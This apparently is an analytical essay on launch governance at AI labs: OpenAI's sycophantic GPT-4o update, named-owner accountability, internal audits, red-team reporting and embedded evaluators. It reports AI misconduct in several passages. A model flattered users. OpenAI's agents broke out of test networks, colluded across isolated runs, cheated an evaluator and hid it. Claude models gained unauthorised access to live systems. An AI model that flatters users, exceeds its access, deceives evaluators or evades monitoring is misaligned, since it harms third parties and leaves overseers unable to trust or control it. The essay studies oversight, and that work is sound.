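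The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that using these ratings weakened the part of its training that had limited flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in a trial with a small share of users. But some expert testers who had talked with the model at length said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it.

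The company therefore had to choose between trusting the good numbers and acting on its testers' vague unease. It launched, and wrote a week later that this had been "the wrong call". The people in charge had already heard the testers' objection, so a better record of it would not have been enough to stop the launch.

OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised several changes:

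- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

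The first promise matters most here because it allows an approver to delay a launch for a reason that can't be quantified. Without it, an approver who trusted the testers would have had to defend a feeling that the charts didn't support.

### Did the numbers win because they were easier to defend?

The release is consistent with a defensive decision. Whoever approved the update could point to the tests and the user trial if it failed, while whoever delayed it would have had only the testers' impressions to show colleagues who wanted to launch. In its second post, OpenAI contrasted the positive results with the testers' "subjective" warnings.

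However, the people who approved the update may have believed the numbers. A user trial collects many opinions and a few testers can be wrong, so it isn't foolish to trust the trial. The testers' warning was also mild, and nothing in the two posts suggests that any of the approvers privately thought the update should wait.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on what users liked, then tested it partly by whether users liked it. Flattery would improve both results, and collecting more data in the trial could not have fixed that. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, because they were judging the model's behaviour and not just enjoying its answers.

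Testers' vague doubts can help identify flawed updates that get good test results. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious behavioural flaw. 90% of the sound updates get good test results, as do 70% of the flawed ones, because no test covers this flaw. That leaves 810 sound updates and 70 flawed ones with good results, so good results only reduce the risk of a flaw from 10% to 8%. Now suppose that, regardless of the test results, testers feel something is off with 60% of the flawed updates and 10% of the sound ones. Among the updates with good results, they will object to 42 of the 70 flawed ones and 81 of the 810 sound ones. An update with good results that testers object to therefore has a 34% chance of being flawed.

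These numbers are invented, and OpenAI may have had no comparable figures for its own testers. A lab could collect them with little effort by scoring testers' forecasts, since bad behaviour in a popular product usually becomes obvious within days. After twenty or thirty updates, each tester would have a track record, which an approver could use to defend acting on that tester's unease.

OpenAI may also have favoured launching regardless of what form the evidence took. Seven weeks before the update, its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, criticised a company post about safety. Fortune (2025) summarised him as arguing that the post tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that burden of proof, a feeling that something was off would not stop a launch, even if nobody worried about blame. Commercial pressure would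 also have favoured launching, since users liked the update.

Other launches could help separate these explanations. If OpenAI also launched models when the numbers were bad and the testers were happy, a preference for launching would explain its decisions better than a preference for numbers. If bad numbers usually stopped a launch, the company either trusted its metrics or found decisions based on them easier to justify. To tell which, a researcher would have to ask approvers in confidence, before they wrote down their reasons, what they expected to happen.

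### A name on every decision

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that labs are organised so that nobody is in a position to refuse. They want a named person to own every consequential decision, and a record that covers five things:

1. who supplied the evidence
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
3. who decided
4. whether anyone could still stop or undo it
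5. what happened afterwards

An independent supervisor inside the lab would read the whole record. The public would see a summary with the name of the decision's owner, whether anyone had challenged the decision, and the result. Only the supervisor would see the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it.

The rule would also apply to earlier choices that make a launch hard to stop, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. In the hypothetical release, the head of safety signed off on the launch, but nobody signed off on the decision to test only in English. Under the proposal, somebody would have had to take responsibility for that decision while there was still time to change it, which could have made a difference.

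After serious harm, or a credible sign that the process had failed, reviewers would publicly judge the decision by what people knew at the time. They would check whether the decision's owner had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. An owner who had done all this could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. This is a form of process accountability that emphasizes how the lab treated its critics.

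The GPT-4o update shows a weakness in that test. An owner could have disclosed the good results, admitted that some testers were uneasy, and written that users preferred the new version. A reviewer might have found nothing wrong. The paper also requires anyone who claims a system is safe to say what would show it to be unsafe, and this would probably have helped more. An owner who tried to name a result that would prove the testers right might have noticed that OpenAI had no test for flattery.

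### Who gets the blame, and who dares to object

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named owner so that responsibility doesn't disappear into a committee, but they say that one person should not answer for a failure of the whole institution. They therefore want the owner to be senior and the review to examine the conditions in which that person worked. The public, though, would know the owner's name and little about those conditions, and after an accident the company would have a strong reason to let the owner take the blame.

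Reviewing decisions only after they cause harm adds to the problem. Suppose a lab records 200 decisions a year, 20 of them badly reasoned. A well-reasoned decision has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a badly reasoned one has a 5% chance. In an average year, the 180 well-reasoned decisions would cause 1.8 cases of harm and the 20 badly reasoned ones would cause one. Almost two-thirds of the reviews would therefore examine well-reasoned decisions, and 19 of the 20 badly reasoned ones would go unreviewed. Outcome bias would then make the well-reasoned decisions under review look worse than they were.

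Reviewing 20 decisions chosen at random would catch two of the bad ones on average, and most of the owners under review would not have had a disaster follow their decision. Random sampling also wouldn't require anyone to notice a sign of failure first, as the proposal does for reviews without an accident.

Publishing the approver's name could also change what they decide. As the earlier example about blame showed, this may correct an approver who is too willing to launch, or make an overcautious one even more cautious.

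Keeping challengers' names from the public protects them from strangers, but most employees probably have more to fear from their managers, as the German survey of defensive decisions suggests. In a team of five, everyone will know who objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly deal with this by requiring that a challenger's pay and promotion not depend on the launch. They compare this protection to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without punishment.

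However, they ask labs to begin by publishing records on their own, because this needs no contract or law, and the independent supervisor would come later. Until then, a lab would presumably have to keep the challengers' names itself, so the people who most want the launch might be able to look them up.

### A complete record that changes nothing

A lab could fill in all five parts of the record and decide exactly as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, for example, that someone could log a real objection after the decision, making it look as if the lab had listened to dissent when it was too late to matter. An outside timestamp, like the ones Ojewale and colleagues suggested for audit logs, would reveal a late entry, but not that executives had privately settled the launch before an objection was logged ahead of the formal decision.

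Rosenbacke and colleagues want to make empty answers harder to give, so they ask every lab to publish a named owner, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative figure, because a high count of stops could mean either good supervision or careless work earlier on.

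Staff could inflate that number too. A team under pressure to show that it welcomes dissent could file objections to the wording of a help page, accept them all, and report that 90% of challenges had changed a decision. An auditor would have to read a sample of the challenges to see whether any had delayed the company's work or cost it money.

A drill would be harder to fake than a sign-off form. A board could send the approver a realistic but false test failure two days before a launch and tell only an outside observer. If the approver stopped the launch, the lab would know that the stop had worked at least once. If he explained the failure away, the board would learn that he was willing to dismiss a failed test, which it could not have learned from a form.

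The proposal is untested. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on theories of governance and about fifty older mechanisms, from referees to bank supervisors, but they acknowledge that none of the theories shows the measures will work. They also say that signing their names doesn't slow down surgeons, pilots or auditors. The experience of New York's bypass surgeons suggests a different problem, that people who are named may avoid the hardest cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention this danger, and it is why the reviews they propose judge the decision and not the outcome.

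### What an internal auditor could check

An internal auditor works for the company but reports to its board, so the executives who want a launch don't control what the board hears. Listed companies and banks have had such auditors for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what these auditors could do in an AI lab. The White House commitments also include an internal team that checks safety controls, though it would lack this independence if it reported to the chief executive.

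Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three levels. An auditor of the model checks whether tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards are reliable. An auditor of the surrounding systems checks things like access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. An auditor of governance checks who can approve a release, how concerns reach senior people, and when someone may override a rule.

| What the auditor examines | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to launches |
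|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Quickly | High | High |
| The surrounding systems | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |

The sign-off process, in the last row, changes much less often than the models, and an auditor can examine it without rare technical skills. But a lab could have an excellent approval process and still launch a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger. An auditor who looked only at governance after the GPT-4o release might have confirmed that the right people had seen the right documents, but only someone who understood the tests could have pointed out that none of them measured sycophancy.

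An internal auditor could fill one of the gaps in the named-owner proposal by reviewing a selection of ordinary decisions. The auditor could compare each sign-off with the messages and drafts that came before it, look for objections that never reached the approver, and count how often senior staff waived a rule. Gomez and colleagues report little evidence that outside assurance in AI labs yet extends to this kind of governance. Most of it is security certificates and tests of particular abilities.

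Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days. A lab that audits its approvals once a year would often discover a mistake after three more models had gone through the same approval process. Gomez and colleagues discuss quarterly, rapid and continuous audits as alternatives, though these would interrupt the development and safety teams more often.

More frequent checks can matter a great deal. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN-mandated panel's account, note that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

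Independence is the other difficulty. Staff auditors know the company and can see sensitive files more safely, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent, though the lab pays its fees. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and pay evaluators from a fund shared between labs. They would also give a supervisor the power to stop a few defined actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. An internal auditor can usually only report, so the board can ignore the report and let the launch go ahead.

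### Twelve launch reports and a resignation

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His team turned the company's test results, risk judgements and deployment decisions into documents that outsiders could understand. He was also the main drafter of the second version of the Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026). This work put him in a strong position to see how OpenAI's written rules compared with its launches.

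Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. He called the culture broken and doubted that particular rules or new laws would be enough to fix it.

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and enough backup that one person's mistake can't cause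 a disaster.

OpenAI noticed the problem with its GPT-4o update within days and could restore the old model, which shows why trial and error appeals to a company. The approach could fail when the harm can't be reversed that way, as when OpenAI's agents had entered another company's systems. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a company which waits for visible harm while AI improves exponentially will respond too late.

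OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These steps address the worry about safeguards more directly than the complaint about pace.

Robinson's account is good evidence that a company can produce detailed safety reports and still, in an experienced insider's view, move too hastily. It can't show that the reports caused the haste or failed to reduce it, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without them. The published extracts don't identify a launch that he thinks should have been delayed. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Marshall still found him a useful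 witness, partly because he joined OpenAI as a sceptic about catastrophic risk, though Robinson may have absorbed some of the company's assumptions.

Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and colleagues who think the launches are careful have less reason to write about them. An anonymous survey of everyone who contributes to a sign-off would be more informative than another resignation statement.

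There is also evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch. In the same week as Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, and The News International reports that OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company had already been slowing its frontier work in August. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny over the escaped agents at the time, which may have made the tests matter more.

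A failed test is the easiest warning to act on, because the approver can show it to anyone who complains about the delay. The people who approved the GPT-4o update had heard from colleagues who thought something was wrong, but no test had failed. OpenAI's promise to block launches over such concerns will be harder to keep when the test results are good, the users are happy and a competitor has just released its own model.

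## Do written red-team findings change what a lab does?

A red-team finding is usually a tester's description of what happened in a conversation rather than a simple pass or fail. Other people then decide how serious the problem is, whether to fix it and how much of the finding to publish. Each of them works from someone else's wording, so a warning can weaken as it is passed on, even if nobody lies.

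### From a tester's notes to a published summary

In the invented release, the finding about the hospital network might pass through five versions.

| Stage | Who writes it | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Tester | Got working steps for entering the network in 5 of 60 long conversations. Tried only English. |
| Red-team report | Lead tester | The model gave usable help in 8% of extended attempts. Testing covered English only. |
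| Severity rating | Safety team | Medium. An attacker would need persistence and some skill. |
| Decision | Head of safety | One success in 60 after we added a filter. Approved, with ten more languages to follow within 30 days. |
| Published summary | Communications staff | Testers found rare weaknesses, which we have addressed. |

Staff could defend every line, but a member of the public would not learn the success rate or the language gap. If each of the four people after the tester keeps an inconvenient detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the public only about 41% of the time. Linking the sign-off to the tester's notes would at least let the approver and any auditor read them directly instead of relying on the versions in between.

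The severity rating is the easiest place to soften a finding. If only a "high" rating can delay a launch, people who want to launch can dispute the rating instead of arguing that the lab should accept a serious danger. The lab could make this harder by defining the ratings before testing starts. Suppose it defines "high" as a success rate above 2%. The first result, 5 in 60, is clearly above that threshold. The retest result, 1 in 60, is just below it, but 60 attempts are too few to show that the true rate is below 2%. To show that with 95% confidence, the testers would need about 150 attempts without a single success.

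People can also delay a finding without disputing it. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026 that include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a working attack, which criminals could copy, but less sense for a flaw in how a lab approves launches, where the main effect of waiting is that the public hears about the problem and the fix on the same day.

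A finding can also reach the right people intact and still be overruled, as happened when testers reported that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

### Findings that did change something

In 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, its staff retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside reviewers then spent several weeks examining the method and recommending improvements. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response, published which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

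Anthropic has described similar changes after US and UK government testers attacked its safeguards against misuse. One of the testers' findings led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of just patching one flaw.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test by two outside researchers. They found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs. The test may have prompted the change, though OpenAI was already under pressure to tighten its controls.

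Findings can also change documents. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR published an updated review, in which it expected changes to the report's public version. By then the model had been in use for about three months.

In all four cases, the lab could respond by changing a test, a safeguard or a text. None shows a lab abandoning a launch because of an outsider's report. Two of the four accounts come from the labs themselves, which have more reason to publicise a finding they acted on than one they ignored.

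Testers haven't always been free to publish their findings. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers needed the company's written approval before publishing. The contract terms and any results they obtained from unreleased models were OpenAI's confidential information. A finding that led to no changes at OpenAI could therefore have stayed secret.

### Auditors who know which answer is wanted

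Of the professionals researchers have studied in experiments, financial auditors are the most similar to red-teamers and evaluators. Both groups examine another organisation's claims, write down what they find and pass it to someone more senior.

*Predecisional Distortion of Evidence as a Consequence of Real-Time Audit Review* (Wilks, 2002) studies how auditors respond when a partner, one of the audit firm's owners, gives an opinion while the work is still under way. Auditors judged from a case whether the client was likely to stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who heard it first interpreted individual pieces of evidence as more favourable to the partner's view, and their overall judgements were closer to it.

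The distortion of individual items matters most for an audit trail. If auditors had only adopted the partner's conclusion, a careful reader might have noticed that it didn't fit the evidence. But they had also slanted their reading of the evidence, so the file would look consistent. Wilks's result suggests that labs could take the simple precaution of having testers record a severity rating before anyone tells them what the head of safety thinks or when the launch is due.

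*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment on the influence of clients' preferences, in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined working for the company whose accounts they were judging, and the rest imagined working for an outside party. On average, those who imagined working for the company were 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules.

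There was no real client or fee to lose, so greed is a poor explanation. The auditors may have sincerely seen the cases differently once they pictured themselves on the company's side. They may also have been acting out how they thought a company's auditor behaves. The researchers chose ambiguous cases, which leave the most room for bias, and auditors would probably have differed less over a clear violation. Red-team findings are often ambiguous too, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's answer would be "usable help" to a criminal.

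The bias could be larger among AI evaluators, who have few agreed standards and no licences, than among accountants, who follow detailed standards and can lose their licences. It could also be smaller, because some AI evaluators refuse fees from the labs they evaluate, while accounting firms usually depend on their clients' fees. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will be closer to the accounting model, because the labs must hire the auditors.

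### The terms for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team is six people from METR and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

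A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out many of the terms.

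| | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | A limited scope for each organisation; six people from Apollo for four months, a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Funding | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free computing credits | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
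| Publication | No company veto | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models; Apollo faces limits on using what employees say |
| Power to stop a launch | None | None |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

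These details would determine whether an evaluator found the researcher's objection in the invented release. She raised it in a chat channel, which an evaluator with employee-like access could plausibly read. An Apollo evaluator at OpenAI would have to hear about it from someone. Even then, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo could publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge. It could also discourage employees from talking, because they would know their remarks might go back to the company for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still tell the public that it refused.

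Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions about risk from its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The ban on vetoes thus protected METR's conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

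Anthropic's reason is credible, because a detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research would help competitors copy it. But most serious findings about a lab will include something confidential. Mowshowitz quotes a term that bars OpenAI from asking Apollo for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI complies. Transluce has a better safeguard, because its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members can compare them with the published version.

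### Can the evaluators afford to upset a lab?

Evaluators read what a lab's staff write, but they also write findings for the lab to read. If they need the lab's money or goodwill, they may soften those findings much as the lab's own staff might.

METR has strong financial independence. It is funded by donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies, though it acknowledges using a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR disclosed, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

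Friendship may well bias evaluators, and the auditor experiment suggests that even an imaginary relationship can. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and wording, and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed a warning threshold, though Anthropic said it hadn't. An evaluator that only wanted to please would have kept quiet. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't overrule it.

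Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI had to approve its embedded staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce hopes to do a second, deeper assessment in early 2027, but the two haven't settled the details, so OpenAI can read the first report before it agrees to the terms of the second. Transluce plans to publish which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, to make it harder for OpenAI to punish Transluce quietly.

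Apollo may lack evidence. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers from Nightingale warned that the access limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report can benefit a lab, because it gives nobody a clear reason to delay a launch and the lab can still say that outsiders looked. That is why Apollo's right to explain its limits matters, although many people will only hear that an assessment took place.

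Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, OpenAI's staff have little reason to treat Goodfire as an outsider they must justify a launch to.

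METR at Anthropic comes closest to an independent audience. Apollo, Transluce and METR's team at OpenAI can reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI largely controls what they have to work with. Wilks's experiment also points to a risk that none of the contracts removes, which is that evaluators who begin with the lab's safety case learn the lab's preferred answer before they weigh the evidence. They could instead read a sample of raw test results and write down a provisional judgement before opening the safety case.

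### The case for wider access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits that go well beyond testing models. Auditors would interview staff and examine training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of how the company makes decisions, and the insides of models. The paper's main argument is that the public can't check most safety claims, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. It adds that a company that chooses what outsiders see can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

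Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best practice of the time, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more internal information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet provide the third or fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. OpenAI's pilots seem too narrow to reach it, because each examines only selected models, tests or training runs.

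Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that a lab can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They recommend disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. They also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true. In the invented release, an approval based on tests in English would lapse when the lab started selling the model in France.

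The contributors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, which could all gain from a larger market for audits. Cotra raises a more serious objection, that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. That is a good reason to distrust a certificate that a model passed, but a weaker argument against access, since researchers who lack good tests need more raw evidence.

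Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the most serious incident of 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### What OpenAI's engineers saw in May

On 21 September, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into parts of the company's systems and Hugging Face's. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, the agents also passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. After OpenAI wiped their message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

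OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand what it meant until its July audit.

Whether better records would have helped depends on what happened to the May observation. If the engineers never wrote it up, a form might have brought it to someone who could connect it with other warnings. If someone did write it up and a colleague closed the ticket as minor, the company needed a second opinion more than another form. It is also easy to judge the engineers unfairly, because the traffic looks alarming to people who know what happened in July, but large networks produce many odd events and most are harmless.

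Connecting records could help engineers judge how serious an alert is. Suppose that one traffic alert in 100 points to a serious problem, and that similar alerts appear in other test runs for half of the serious alerts but only 2% of the harmless ones. An engineer who sees a single alert would put the risk at 1%. If she saw in a shared log that the same thing had happened in other runs, she would put it at about 20% and have a much stronger reason to stop the tests. For this to work, she would have to check the log, or the lab would need software that checked it automatically.

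### Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of model tests, and it found three incidents and later a fourth. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment run by another organisation and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's live systems. Mowshowitz gives almost the same figure, but for the number of times models had unintended internet access rather than the number of transcripts searched.

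The search shows the value of keeping complete logs. Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000, so an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 3% chance of seeing even one incident. Random checks can work well for launch decisions, which number in the hundreds and may often be flawed, but to find rare events in huge logs a lab has to search everything. Even a full search may miss some, since Anthropic's first pass missed at least a quarter of the incidents unless the company widened its search after finding the first three.

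The transcripts let Anthropic find and count its mistakes later, which is valuable, but they did not improve its original decisions about how to run the tests or lead it to notice the incidents at the time. People setting up a test are unlikely to check the network settings more carefully because of a transcript they don't expect anyone to read. A lab could avoid waiting for a competitor's disclosure by deciding, before each round of tests, who will search the transcripts, what they will look for and by what date.
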